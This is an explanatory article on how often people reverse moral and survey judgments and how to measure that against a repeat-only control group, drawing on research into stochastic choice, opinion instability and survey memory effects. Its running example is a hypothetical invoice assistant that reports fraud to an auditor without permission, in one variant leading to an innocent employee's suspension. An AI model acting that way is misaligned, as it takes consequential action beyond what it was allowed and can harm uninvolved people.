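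Keswani and colleagues also found that people were less stable on choices that were difficult for them personally. They used each person's answers to the other choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, and called a choice difficult if those weights gave the two patients similar scores. People who considered more features were also less stable. The researchers conclude that the instability is not just random noise, because it is related to how people make their decisions.

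But noise can also increase with difficulty, since the Bradley–Terry model predicts more wavering between near-equal options even if people's values never change. The measure of difficulty is also partly circular, because someone who answers at random will appear to give almost no weight to any feature, which makes every choice look difficult for them.

### Did people's values change as well as their answers?

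To look for deeper changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often that person's models made the same predictions. Agreement declined slightly as the time between sessions increased (correlation −0.12). Ordinary noise would lower agreement between any two sessions, but it would not by itself lower agreement more over longer gaps. The small decline is therefore some evidence of gradual change, though growing boredom could have caused part of it.

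The researchers then divided participants into four groups, according to whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median:

| Answers | Fitted models | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also narrowed down, from a more complex starting point |
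| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little; they kept weighing many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The weights they gave to different features moved around |

The changes in the first two groups have at least two explanations. People may have worked out what mattered to them as they made more choices, or they may have become tired and started taking shortcuts. A developer would want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

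For the last group, it is hard to know how much of the movement was real. A model fitted to 60 inconsistent answers will give different weights each time, even if the person's values stay constant. The researchers report that this group's total movement grew strongly over the sessions, but they measured it by adding up squared changes, and such a total cannot fall. Their attempt to predict people's later choices provides better evidence. For this group, a model trained on one session generally made more errors the further ahead it had to predict, and the trend was clear for three of the four training sessions. If people's answers had been noisy but their values constant, the model would have made many errors, but no more for distant sessions than for near ones.

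### From instability to a reversal rate

The figures in both kidney studies measure how often people depart from their own usual answer, so they are not reversal rates. If someone chooses patient A eight times and patient B twice, A is the usual answer and the person's instability is 20%. Instability cannot exceed 50%, because the usual answer is the more common one. A reversal rate compares only two answers, either of which may be the unusual one.

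If a person departs from their usual answer with probability m, independently each time, two of their answers differ with probability 2m(1 − m), the same formula as for the error rate. For the person with 20% instability, this probability is 32%.

A study's average instability can't simply go into this formula, because people differ. If μ is the mean of m across people and σ is its standard deviation, then

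average reversal rate = 2μ(1 − μ) − 2σ²

For one controversial case in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, mean instability was 14.2%, with a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points. The first term is 2 × 0.142 × 0.858, or 0.244, and the second is 2 × 0.141², or 0.040. Subtracting the second from the first gives a reversal rate of about 20%.

Two imaginary groups with the same average instability, 14.2%, can have different reversal rates if that instability is spread differently among their members. In the first group, everybody departs from their usual answer 14.2% of the time, and the reversal rate is 24%. In the second, 28.4% of people choose between the two answers at random every time, and the rest always give the same answer. Half of the random choosers' pairs of answers differ and none of the others' do, so the reversal rate is only 14.2%. The second rate is lower because all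 the unusual answers come from people who already waver as much as possible. Without the standard deviation, the average instability, μ, gives only a range for the reversal rate, from μ to 2μ(1 − μ).

Part of the measured spread is also due to chance. If everyone had the same 14.2% chance of departing from their usual answer and gave ten answers, some would depart three times and others never, and the standard deviation would still be about 11 points. Removing this chance variation leaves real differences between people with a standard deviation of about 9 points, and raises the estimated reversal rate from 20% to about 23%.

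The conversion assumes that the order of the answers doesn't matter. A participant who chooses patient A in the first five sessions and patient B in the last five may have changed their mind just once. Their instability figure is 50%, the same as for someone who answers by flipping a coin, although only one of the nine pairs of consecutive answers is a reversal. An instability figure therefore can't separate changed views from noise any better than a reversal rate can.

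### Borderline and clear-cut behaviour

On a common scale, the results look like this:

| Judgment | Average instability | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney choice, uncontroversial (Boerstler and colleagues) | about 1% | 1–2% |
| Kidney choice, most stable of six (Keswani and colleagues) | 6% | 6–11% |
| Surgeon dilemma (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | – | 8% |
| Average of six dilemmas (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | – | 14% |
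| Gas dilemma (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | – | 20% |
| Kidney choice, one controversial case (Boerstler and colleagues) | 14.2% | 20–23% |
| Kidney choice, least stable of six (Keswani and colleagues) | 20% | 20–32% |

The invoice assistant is a borderline case because it exposes fraud but acts without permission. Its invented baseline of 18% is well within the range for hard moral choices, and a real study of similar behaviour could reasonably expect 15% to 25%. Nearly everyone would presumably approve of an assistant that refuses to help an employee forge an invoice, so the baseline for that case might be only a few per cent.

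Researchers can roughly tell which kind of case they have before anyone judges twice. Keswani and colleagues found, as earlier work had, that individuals were least stable on the choices people disagreed about most. The upper limit from the previous section also applies. If 97% of people approve of a behaviour, two people picked at random will disagree about 6% of the time, so the baseline reversal rate can't be much above 6% unless something shifts everyone's views between the two judgments.

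The same number of reversals can therefore mean opposite things, depending on the baseline, which is the share of people who reverse without new information. Suppose 20 of 200 people reverse their judgments after reading a fuller account of a behaviour. If the behaviour is clear-cut and the baseline is 2%, about 4 of them would have reversed anyway, and the account probably caused most of the other 16 reversals. If the behaviour is borderline and the baseline is 20%, about 40 people would have reversed without the account, so it seems to have made judgments more stable.

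New information can also turn a clear-cut case into a borderline one. People who read only that an assistant reported a fraud may approve with little hesitation, then learn that the evidence was thin and an innocent employee was suspended. Suppose the error rate is 1% at the first judgment and 11% at the second, where 11% is about the error rate that a 20% reversal rate implies. Then 12% of the informed group would reverse, or 24 people rather than 4, even if nobody's underlying view had changed. The information would have caused the extra reversals by making people less sure. If they judged a third time, most of them would probably go back to approving.

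## Why the same person answers the same question differently

How much a fuller account changes the reversal rate depends on why people's answers vary. Economists and psychologists have several explanations, called models of stochastic choice. In some, a reversal is a mistake. In others it is a real change of taste, and in one, people reverse on purpose. Several of these models can produce the repeat-only group's 18%, so that figure alone doesn't show which is right.

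In the simplest model, the error rate e is the same for every question. Every question should then have the same reversal rate, but the rates for sacrificial dilemmas ranged from 8% to 20%. The true-and-error model can give each question its own error rate, but this doesn't explain why people err more on some questions than on others.

### A noisy comparison with a threshold

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model that explains why the same person can answer the same question differently. Each time people judge the invoice assistant's behaviour, they form an impression made up of a lasting leaning plus random noise, and they approve if the impression is above a threshold. Noise rarely changes the answer of someone with a strong leaning, but it often decides the answer of someone whose leaning is near the threshold.

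The Bradley–Terry model used for reward models has the same structure. The difference between the two answers' scores is the leaning, and the noise follows a slightly different curve. The model implies that annotators will reverse their choice about 9% of the time when one answer scores 3 points higher than the other, and almost 50% of the time when it scores 0.2 points higher.

Let d be a person's distance from the borderline in units of noise (standard deviations), positive for those who lean towards approval. The probability of approving is Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If nothing changes between the two judgments,

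reversal rate = 2Φ(d)[1 − Φ(d)]

Now suppose that a fuller account lowers d by 0.5 before the second judgment:

| Distance at first (d) | Approval, first judgment | Approval, second judgment | Reversal rate without the account | Reversal rate with the account | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 40% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 4 points |
| 1 | 84% | 69% | 26.7% | 36.9% | 10 points |
| 2 | 98% | 93% | 4.4% | 8.7% | 4 points |

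At d = 2 the increase is small because most people are still far from the threshold. At d = 0.25 the account has a large effect on approval, but borderline cases already reverse almost half the time without it. The account raises switches from approval to disapproval from 24% to 36% and lowers switches the other way from 24% to 16%, so total reversals rise only from 48% to 52%.

If p is the probability of approving at first and p′ the probability after reading the account, then

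increase in reversal rate = (p − p′)(2p − 1)

The first factor is the fall in approval. The second is zero for someone exactly on the borderline between approval and disapproval, so an account can turn that person firmly against the assistant without raising the expected reversal rate.

A change in noise alone also changes the reversal rate. Suppose someone at d = 1 is given a long, confusing account that doubles the noise in their second judgment but doesn't change their leaning. They are now half a unit of noise from the threshold, and the reversal rate rises from 27% to 37%, the same as if the account had lowered d by 0.5. If the account instead halves the noise by clearing up an ambiguity, the rate falls to 17%.

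In the invoice example, an error rate of 0.10 puts the true approvers at d = 1.28 and the true disapprovers at d = −1.28. The account could have raised the informed group's reversal rate to 34% by making everyone's second judgment about 2.4 times as noisy, or by moving everyone about one unit towards disapproval. The number of approvals helps to separate these explanations. It would fall from 148 to about 101 with the shift, but it would also fall to about 124 with more noise, because noisier answers are closer to an even split, so a fall in approval alone doesn't prove that the account persuaded anyone.

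### Preferences that vary from occasion to occasion

In another family of models, people report their preferences correctly every time, but the preferences vary with mood, company or whatever they have just been reading. The equations can be the same as Thurstone's, but here a participant who approves on Monday and disapproves a week later reported their view correctly both times. The error rate e is then zero, and every reversal is a change of view, though possibly a brief one.

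If preferences vary in this way, someone who answers the same question three times within a minute should give the same answer each time. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) used this prediction in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* to test whether people instead vary their answers on purpose. They asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries and paid them for one randomly selected choice. In the first part, each question came up several times, far apart and without warning. In a later part, they told the students in advance that questions would repeat, then asked seven of the ten questions three times in a row.

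When the repeats were far apart, 90% of students gave different answers to at least one question. When the repeats came in a row, 71% still did. In both parts, students changed their answers almost only on what the researchers called hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. On each hard question, between 33% and 48% of students varied their answers even though they knew it was a repeat, compared with at most 6% on each of the other questions.

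These figures aren't reversal rates. The 71% is the share of people who varied on at least one of seven questions. Three answers that don't all match must split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs differ. The 33% to 48% on hard questions therefore becomes a reversal rate of 22% to 32%.

Afterwards the researchers asked the students why they had varied their answers in the consecutive repeats. Two coders classified the explanations and agreed on 52 of the students who had varied their answers. Of these, 41 (79%) said they had done so deliberately, usually to spread their risk, and only six said they had changed their minds. In the first part, 29% of students also paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose for them.

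A follow-up experiment used a choice closer to a moral judgment. Students chose between $13 each for themselves and two other people, and a split of $17 for themselves, $27 for one of the others and $1 for the other. Of 57 students who answered three times in a row, 42% varied their answers.

### The case for strength of preference

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, reply that noisy comparisons explain most inconsistency better. Agranov and Ortoleva had argued that the hard questions were not simply those with the closest lotteries, because differences in expected utility did little to predict inconsistency once they controlled for which questions were hard. But the lotteries' average payoffs differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and at least 15 in the easy ones. The label "hard" already contained most of the information about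 closeness, so the analysis couldn't separate the two.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 103 students 37 pairs of lotteries, each repeated four times but never in a row. Thirty of the pairs were new, and most of these fell between the old hard and easy pairs in difficulty. Students varied their answers on 50% of the hard pairs, 16% of the new pairs and 1.5% of the easy pairs. The researchers also estimated each student's attitude to risk from 20 other choices, and found that students were more consistent when the two lotteries were further apart by these estimates.

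The students then saw the same pairs again and could choose a mixture, such as a three-in-four chance of one lottery and a one-in-four chance of the other. If they had been randomising on purpose earlier, their four answers should have resembled the mixtures they now chose. The proportions matched in only 15% of the 945 cases where a student chose a mixture.

An exact match is a strict test, since someone who flips a fair coin four times gets two heads and two tails only 37.5% of the time. But the published counts don't fit random mixing on a looser test either. In 61% of these cases the student had earlier given the same answer all four times, while random mixing at the rates the students chose would have produced this in about 25%.

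The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people randomise when a study makes the option to do so obvious, and their new experiments didn't test questions repeated in a row. They also suggest that announcing the repeats may have made students think the researchers wanted varied answers. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, accept that changing preferences and mistakes cause inconsistency, and describe deliberate randomisation as an additional cause. They cite a German university admissions system that asked applicants for several rankings and used one at random. 14% of students submitted inconsistent rankings even though they had no strategic reason to.

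Deliberate randomisation is probably rare in the invoice example. Nobody tells the participants that the question will be repeated, a week passes between the judgments, and no money depends on either, so they have no risk to spread. Someone who feels torn might still mark "approve" once and "disapprove" once to express both feelings. This is more likely if the two questions are close together and the researchers have announced the repeat.

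Jenke and King found something similar in voting. They asked respondents to vote for four offices and told them that one candidate had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice. Voting for that candidate every time gives the best chance of a good result, but 45% of respondents didn't. Across eight variants, about half didn't follow the best strategy.

The researchers see this as a sign of probability matching, in which people choose an option about as often as they think it is right. Someone who is 70% sure would choose the more likely option 70% of the time, and would give different answers on two occasions 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) without any change in belief. But the respondents made all their choices in one sitting, and in one variant they divided ten votes between the candidates. Splitting choices like this may be hedging, so it is weak evidence about why people reverse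 a single judgment a week later.

### What response times add

We can infer that a person who approves 60 times out of 100 leans towards approval on average only if we make an assumption about the noise, such as that it is symmetric. Without one, the 60 approvals might be mild and the 40 disapprovals strong. If each approval has a strength of 1 and each disapproval a strength of 3, the average leaning is (60 − 120)/100 = −0.6, on the side of disapproval. No number of yes-or-no answers can rule this out without such an assumption.

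Response times can sometimes show whether a changed answer is noise or an informed change, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. A standard explanation is that people accumulate noisy evidence until it favours one option by enough. When the options are nearly tied, this takes longer and people more often choose the one they like less.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, turned this regularity into a theorem. Let p be the share of answers that are approvals, and let F_A(t) and F_D(t) be the shares of approvals and of disapprovals that people give within t seconds. If

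p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_D(t) for every t

then the average leaning cannot be on the side of disapproval. In words, if approvals are never behind disapprovals in the running count, at any number of seconds after the question appears, the person leans towards approval or is exactly balanced.

If stronger leanings always produce faster answers, then the answers given within t seconds are those whose strength exceeds some level. The condition therefore means that at least as many approvals as disapprovals reach any given level of strength, so the average can't be negative. The researcher doesn't need to know how much faster a strong leaning makes people answer, only that it does so equally for both answers.

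In the example with 60 mild approvals and 40 strong disapprovals, the disapprovals come faster. After three seconds there might be 30 disapprovals and 5 approvals, which violates the condition. This is a reason not to infer approval from the 60%, though it doesn't prove a leaning towards disapproval.

Two judgments per person are far too few to apply the theorem to individuals, but Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) extend the method to survey answers from whole groups in *Time is Knowledge*. They show that, before an experiment begins, response times can indicate which of two groups has more people close to indifference, and that this group's answers should change more in response to a treatment. Using data from an earlier experiment, they correctly predicted the results of the great majority of comparisons between subgroups.

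In the invoice example, participants who answer slowly at the first judgment may be the most likely to change their approval when they read the fuller account. But under the threshold model, people near the borderline already reverse often, so their reversal rate may rise less than other people's even if their approval falls the most.

Other things also affect how quickly people answer. Benkert and colleagues discuss habitual slowness, which researchers can adjust for with a baseline question, and the complexity of the question, which they can't adjust for this way. A fuller account makes the question more complicated for the informed group alone, so comparing the two groups' speeds at the second judgment would be misleading.

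Very fast answers may also come from people who haven't read the question. When Jenke and King randomly limited how long respondents could spend on each question, about half reversed their answers with a two-second limit, about what chance would produce, compared with 26% with a six-second limit. An analysis that treats every fast answer as a strong opinion would count the least attentive participants as the most certain.

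### Do unstable answers mean that people have no opinion?

Political scientists have long disagreed about the same problem. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) argued that many people have no real opinion even on issues that politicians fight over, and that when an interviewer asks, they politely pick an answer almost at random. Ghafouri and colleagues had these non-attitudes in mind when they classified ratings in PRISM.

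In the strictest version, everyone either has a fixed opinion or guesses with even odds. Half of those who guess reverse their answer, so a reversal rate of 18% means that 36% of people have no opinion. This fits the repeat-only group perfectly. If 72 of the 200 guess, 112 always approve and 16 always disapprove, the expected counts are 130, 18, 18 and 34, the same as with an error rate of 0.10.

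A third judgment from each person would distinguish between the two explanations. Under either one, about 54 people would give mixed answers over the three judgments. If these people are guessing, 27 should approve twice and 27 should disapprove twice. If they have views and sometimes err, about 40 should approve twice and 14 should disapprove twice, because most of the group truly approves.

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) modelled the vagueness of survey questions and their answer options. He applied the estimates to the main earlier study and attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to this vagueness rather than to the respondents. On this account, people have stable attitudes but can't map them reliably onto the options. The same participant might read "emails the company's auditor" as a routine query one week and as a formal accusation the next.

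Jenke and King doubt both explanations. They cite decades of research against Converse's view, in which ordinary people show real preferences that are hard to change. They also question Achen's explanation because questionnaires have improved greatly since 1948 while instability has not fallen. Instability ranged from 11% to 33% in an election survey from that year and averaged 23% across 53 of their own surveys. When they compared four older election questions with improved versions, none of the differences in instability was statistically significant.

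But better wording can remove a bias without making a question less vague, and the question appears to matter more in another of their results. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation, answered on a seven-point scale. The gap is partly because a seven-point scale offers more ways to change an answer, but the question's length and difficulty probably matter too.

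Converse's explanation may also suit opinions about AI behaviour better than political opinions. Most people have heard arguments about taxes or abortion for years, but few have considered whether software should report fraud without asking. Some participants in the invoice example may have no opinion until they read the question.

### A changing sample of considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people have reasons on both sides of most issues, rather than no opinion. They answer by averaging the few reasons that come to mind, and recent thoughts are more likely to come up. If 80% of someone's reasons favour approval and each answer depends on one reason picked at random, that person will approve 80% of the time, and two of their answers to the same question will differ 32% of the time.

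In one example, a teacher strongly favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher's answers were sincere both times and showed no sign of inner conflict.

To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman interviewed people twice, a month apart, and asked what came to mind about three policy questions. When people explained themselves after answering, those whose reasons all favored the same side across both interviews repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the question. Those whose reasons were evenly split repeated their answer 50% to 59% of the time.

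People asked for their reasons after answering may justify the answer they just gave, in which case someone who switches sides will give reasons for both. The pattern was weaker among people who gave their reasons before answering, at 73% to 88% against 54% to 63%. Zaller and Feldman attribute this to errors in coding the remarks, but justifying answers afterward would have the same effect. They also found that mixed reasons within a single interview hardly predicted whether people would change their answer, so asking participants once whether they feel torn may miss most of those who will change theirs.

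Later evidence is divided. Jenke and King asked the same priming question each time before repeating a question, to bring the same considerations to mind, but answers remained about as unstable as before. Perhaps one prime isn't enough to determine what else people think of. In another experiment, they tracked the eyes of 609 respondents. The more a respondent's gaze path through the question differed between the two occasions, the more likely they were to reverse their answer. This fits the idea that people attend to different things each time.

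### When a later answer is informed

Under these theories, "informed" means different things when applied to the second answer in the invoice example. If Thurstone is right, the account changes the probability that a person approves, and a single reversal could still be noise. If preferences vary with the occasion, both answers were true when the person gave them, and coming later does not make the second more authoritative. If the person randomises on purpose, each answer is a random draw, so the account matters only if it changes the probabilities the person uses.

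If Converse is right, a participant who guessed "approve" and disapproves after reading more had no approval to withdraw. The second answer may be that person's first real opinion. Reversals are also a poor way to count such people. Suppose that 72 of the informed group have no opinion at first and that the account convinces all of them to disapprove. Only 36 of them reverse, because the other 36 had already guessed "disapprove". If nobody else changes, the reversal rate is 18%, the same as in the repeat-only group, even though 72 people have formed an informed opinion.

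If Achen is right, the account may mainly clarify the question. Someone who approved of a routine query to the auditor might disapprove on learning that the email accused a named employee. That person would have disapproved of an accusation all along. They now know more about what the assistant did, but their view of what assistants should do hasn't changed. A more precise first description could have prevented the reversal.

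Zaller and Feldman's theory raises a different difficulty, because a reminder can change people's answers without teaching them anything. They cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia. Similarly, a fuller account that dwells on a suspended employee might make participants think about fairness for ten minutes and forget about the fraud. They would withdraw their approval because of the account, but they might approve again a month later, when fairness and the fraud are equally likely to come to mind.

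## Measuring the baseline with a group that learns nothing new

A repeat-only group can supply the baseline for the informed group's 34%, whichever explanation of unstable answers is right. Some participants guess, some waver, and some think of different considerations each time, but random assignment spreads them about evenly between the two groups. The only systematic difference is then that the informed group receives the fuller account.

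### Running the study

For the invoice example, the design has five steps:

1. All 400 participants read the short description and mark "approve" or "disapprove". They also judge a dozen other behaviours, which makes any one answer harder to remember.
2. A week passes. Participants know that there will be a second session, but not that the questions will be the same.
3. When they return, the researchers assign them to the two groups at random. They do this separately for the 296 people who approved and the 104 who disapproved, so each group gets 148 approvers.
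4. The informed group reads the fuller account. The repeat-only group reads an equally long text about something unrelated.
5. Everyone reads the short description again and answers the same question, in the same words and with the same two options. Nobody sees their first answer, and the behaviours come in a new random order.

The question's wording has to stay the same because a question such as "Would you still approve?" hints at the answer the researcher expects. The order of the behaviours should change because a behaviour can look mild after a worse one. A fixed order would repeat that contrast at both judgments and help people remember their sequence of answers.

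The unrelated text gives both groups the same amount of reading, so they should be about equally tired when they judge again. An article about a software failure would be a bad choice because it could itself turn people against the assistant. Even with a good choice of text, researchers need additional groups to tell whether the informed group understood the behaviour better or just picked up a disapproving tone in the account.

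### Why a published rate is no substitute

Reversal rates vary too much between cases for a researcher to safely borrow a baseline from a different case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used the same interval, question and answer scale for the surgeon and diverted gas cases, yet the reversal rates were 8% and 20%. Of the informed group's 34 percentage points, a researcher would attribute 26 to the fuller account using the first rate, but 14 using the second.

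A published reversal rate for exactly the same description would be better, but it would still come from different people in a different week. If a big news story about AI breaks during the study, it will change some answers in both groups. The repeat-only group's reversal rate will include that effect, but a rate from the year before won't.

### How long to wait

If people judge the same thing twice within a few minutes, some will remember their first answer and repeat it. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) found in their experiment in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* that 60% of respondents could correctly reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes earlier. Most of them could have done so without remembering it, because their opinion hadn't changed or they guessed well. The researchers estimated that 17% of those who were correct, or about 10% of all respondents, relied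 on memory.

If a share m of the repeat-only group repeats its answers from memory and the rest judge afresh, then

observed baseline = (1 − m) × baseline without memory

If m is 10%, the 18% baseline in the invoice example would fall only to about 16%. Memory could matter more here than in that experiment, though, because "approve" is easier to remember than a point on a long scale. If half the group repeated its answers from memory, the baseline would be 9%.

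A baseline that is too low makes the fuller account look more effective than it was, unless people in the informed group also repeat their first answers from memory. They may do so less often, because having just read the account gives them a reason to judge again. In that case, they might still reverse 34% of the time, and the apparent effect would grow from 16 points to 25. But if half of them also repeated their first answers, their reversal rate would fall to 17% and the apparent effect to 8 points.

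Waiting a little longer within the same session doesn't seem to make people forget their earlier answers. Schwarz and colleagues found no decline in memory as the gap grew, and a task designed to interfere with memory didn't reduce it either. In another survey experiment, Rettig, Höhne and Blom (*Memory Effects*, 2022) found that people who had given extreme answers recalled them better than people who had given moderate ones. This is slightly reassuring, because people with extreme views would rarely reverse anyway, and the people near the borderline, who account for most reversals, probably remember their answers least well.

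A gap of months brings a different problem, because views change and events intervene. Subtracting the repeat-only group's rate removes the effect of any event that influences both groups equally. It doesn't help if the repeat-only group learns from the news what the informed group learns from the fuller account. If a quarter of the repeat-only group learned the same facts from a newspaper and reacted the same way, the baseline would rise to 22% (0.75 × 18% + 0.25 × 34%). The apparent effect would shrink from 16 points to 12, even though the account's actual effect hadn't changed.

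One to two weeks is a reasonable compromise for judgments like these. Rehren's comparison suggests that much of the instability in moral judgments is already present after a week, so waiting longer would probably increase outside influence more than it reduced memory of the first ratings. Some memory may survive much longer waits, which is why Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) tested survey respondents' recall after four months. The interval must be the same for both groups.

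### Does the first question change the second answer?

People may also stick to an earlier answer to appear consistent, or the first question may lead them to notice stories about AI during the week that they would otherwise have skipped. Both groups answer the first question, so the effect of simply having been asked cancels out when the researcher compares them. It doesn't fully cancel out if the first question changes how people respond to the fuller account.

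Political scientists have tested this with survey experiments. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs that asked for an opinion only after the treatment with ones that also asked before it. Across six studies, the two designs tended to give the same results.

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the test with 13,163 people and did find a difference. They ran six experiments in each of three samples, and in 16 of the 18 comparisons the effect was smaller when people had already answered a version of the question. On average it was 20% smaller (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%). One experiment resembles the invoice example because it told people a fact, that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the US federal budget.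 In one sample, this raised support for foreign aid by 11 points on a 100-point scale among people asked only afterwards, and by 7 points among people also asked before.

The larger study is more convincing on this point, because the earlier one could easily have missed a reduction of a fifth. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most experiments, because doing so roughly halved the standard error of the estimated effects. Anyone studying reversals has to ask twice, but should expect the first question to reduce the measured effect of the account.

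Consistency pressure is a plausible cause of the shrinkage. In three of the experiments, the researchers asked people whether their view had changed since the first question. Among those whose reply matched their actual answers, the effect shrank by 54%, compared with 2% among the rest. But the treatment made people more likely to misreport whether they had changed, so comparing the two groups isn't fair, and Jordan and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive. Moving the two questions further apart in the survey didn't reduce the shrinkage. Most people finished the survey in 5 to 10 minutes, so the study can't show whether a week's gap would reduce it.

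The same follow-up question shows why researchers can't simply ask participants whether they changed their minds. About 30% of the answers in those three experiments changed. In half of these cases the person reported no change, and in another 11% the person reported a change in the opposite direction. (The 30% isn't a baseline, because it combines people who received the treatment with people who didn't.)

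The standard way to check for an effect of the first question is the Solomon four-group design, which the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949. It adds two groups who judge only once:

| Group | Judges in week one | Reads the fuller account | Judges in week two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat-only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Informed, asked once | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uninformed, asked once | No | No | Yes |

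The researcher compares approval in week two. If the account lowers approval by 20 points among people asked once and by 16 points among people asked twice, asking the first question has hidden a fifth of the account's effect. Comparing the two uninformed groups also shows whether the first question alone changes approval. The two added groups have no reversal rate, because nobody in them has a first answer to reverse. So the researcher can detect a distortion in the reversal figures but can't determine exactly how many reversals are missing.

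### People who leave before the second judgment

A second session also means losing some participants. Diaz and Rossiter (2026), in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, point out that asking twice gives the expected precision only if the number of participants stays the same. A smaller sample makes the results less certain, but losing different kinds of people from the two groups is worse because it can bias the comparison.

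Suppose 40 people in the informed group give up halfway through the fuller account, while everyone in the repeat-only group finishes. If all 40 would have kept their first answer, the researchers will record 68 reversals among the 160 who finish, or 42.5%. If all 40 would have reversed, the researchers will record only 28 reversals, or 17.5%, which is slightly below the baseline. The same account could therefore appear to have a very large effect or none.

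This is why the researchers in the invoice example assign people to groups only when they return. Anyone who drops out during the week leaves before being assigned, so these dropouts can't bias the comparison between groups. They do limit whom the results describe, since people who return may be more patient or more interested than the rest. People can still leave while reading, after they have been assigned, but the unrelated text should make that about as likely in both groups.

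The researchers should report how many people left each group and how those people had first answered. Equal numbers are reassuring, but the remaining groups could still differ, because the informed group might lose people who were upset by the account while the repeat-only group loses people who were bored.

### The trap of following only approvers

A developer worried about people withdrawing approval may question again only those who approved at first. In the repeat-only group, 12% of those people disapprove a week later. None of them can move towards approval, so approval among them falls from 100% to 88%. In the whole group, approval stays at 74% because just as many people switch the other way (35% of the smaller group who first disapproved).

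This is regression to the mean. When researchers select people for an extreme first answer, some of those answers were extreme partly by chance, so the second answers are less extreme on average. Under the true-and-error model, 4 of the 148 approvers actually disapprove and marked the wrong answer. Most of these 4 correct their mistake at the second judgment, while about 14 of the 144 true approvers make a new one.

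The size of the drop depends on how popular the behaviour is, even if people are equally reliable. If only 40 of 200 people truly approve of a behaviour and the error rate is still 0.10, 52 people approve at first and 18 of them withdraw their approval, which is 35% instead of 12%. The people who approve of the unpopular behaviour are no less reliable, so the larger drop doesn't show that their approval was shallower.

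Ratings on a scale also regress toward the mean. If the spread of ratings is the same both times, the expected distance of a person's second rating from the mean is the first rating's distance multiplied by the test-retest correlation. With the average correlation of 0.66 from the sacrificial dilemmas, people who start 2 points above the mean will be about 1.3 points above it, on average, a week later. If a study follows up only its most satisfied users, their average satisfaction rating will fall even if nothing has happened to them.

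Comparing informed approvers with repeat-only approvers removes this error, since noise alone would lead 12% of each group to withdraw their approval. But following only approvers leaves out the people who first disapproved. Suppose the account is so confusing that it raises the error rate at the second judgment from 0.10 to 0.30 and persuades nobody. Then 46 of the 148 approvers (31%) withdraw their approval, well above the baseline, and the developer would probably conclude that the facts had turned people against the assistant. But 22 of the 52 people who first disapproved (42%, compared with a baseline of 35%) now approve, which would suggest another explanation.

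### What McNemar's test can show

McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether approval changed when the same people answer twice. It ignores everyone who gave the same answer both times. If b people move from approval to disapproval and c people move the other way, the statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c)

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the repeat-only group, b and c are both 18, so the statistic is zero. If 30 people had moved towards disapproval and 6 towards approval, the statistic would be 16, and a split that uneven would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 studies.

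The test is a useful check on the repeat-only group. A significant result there means that something moved people in one direction even though the researchers told them nothing. The cause might have been a news story or the experience of being asked.

The test doesn't measure how many people reversed their judgments. The statistic is zero whether three people move each way or 50 do. An account that persuaded 20 approvers to disapprove and 20 disapprovers to approve would change 40 people's judgments without affecting the statistic.

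A significant result doesn't identify the cause either. With the confusing account, 46 people withdraw approval and 22 begin to approve, which gives a McNemar statistic of 8.5 (p = 0.004) although nobody's view has changed. The informed group also needs to be compared with the repeat-only group. If both groups move towards disapproval by the same amount, McNemar's test may be significant in each even though the account had no effect on approval.

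### Rating chatbot answers again after acting on them

Studies in which people rate AI answers again after learning more usually lack a comparison group that rates the answers again without learning anything new. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, for example, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension called BITE with eight people for two weeks. When a participant talked to a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as homework or travel, the extension prompted them to rate the conversation. It prompted them again if an email that seemed related arrived later. Participants rated 71 of 182 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

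Many of the second ratings were less favourable:

| Quality rated | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Ordinary rating noise should produce about as many rises as falls. If the 40 changes in the trust ratings were independent, McNemar's statistic would be 14.4, and noise would be an unlikely explanation. But the ratings came from only eight people, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues report a much weaker result for trust (p = 0.045) and no significant change for the other qualities. They report p = 0.068 for the clarity ratings, even though all 29 changes were falls. Their test gives that value when only four people change and all four move in the same direction, so perhaps the researchers used one figure per participant and about half of the participants accounted for all 29 falls.

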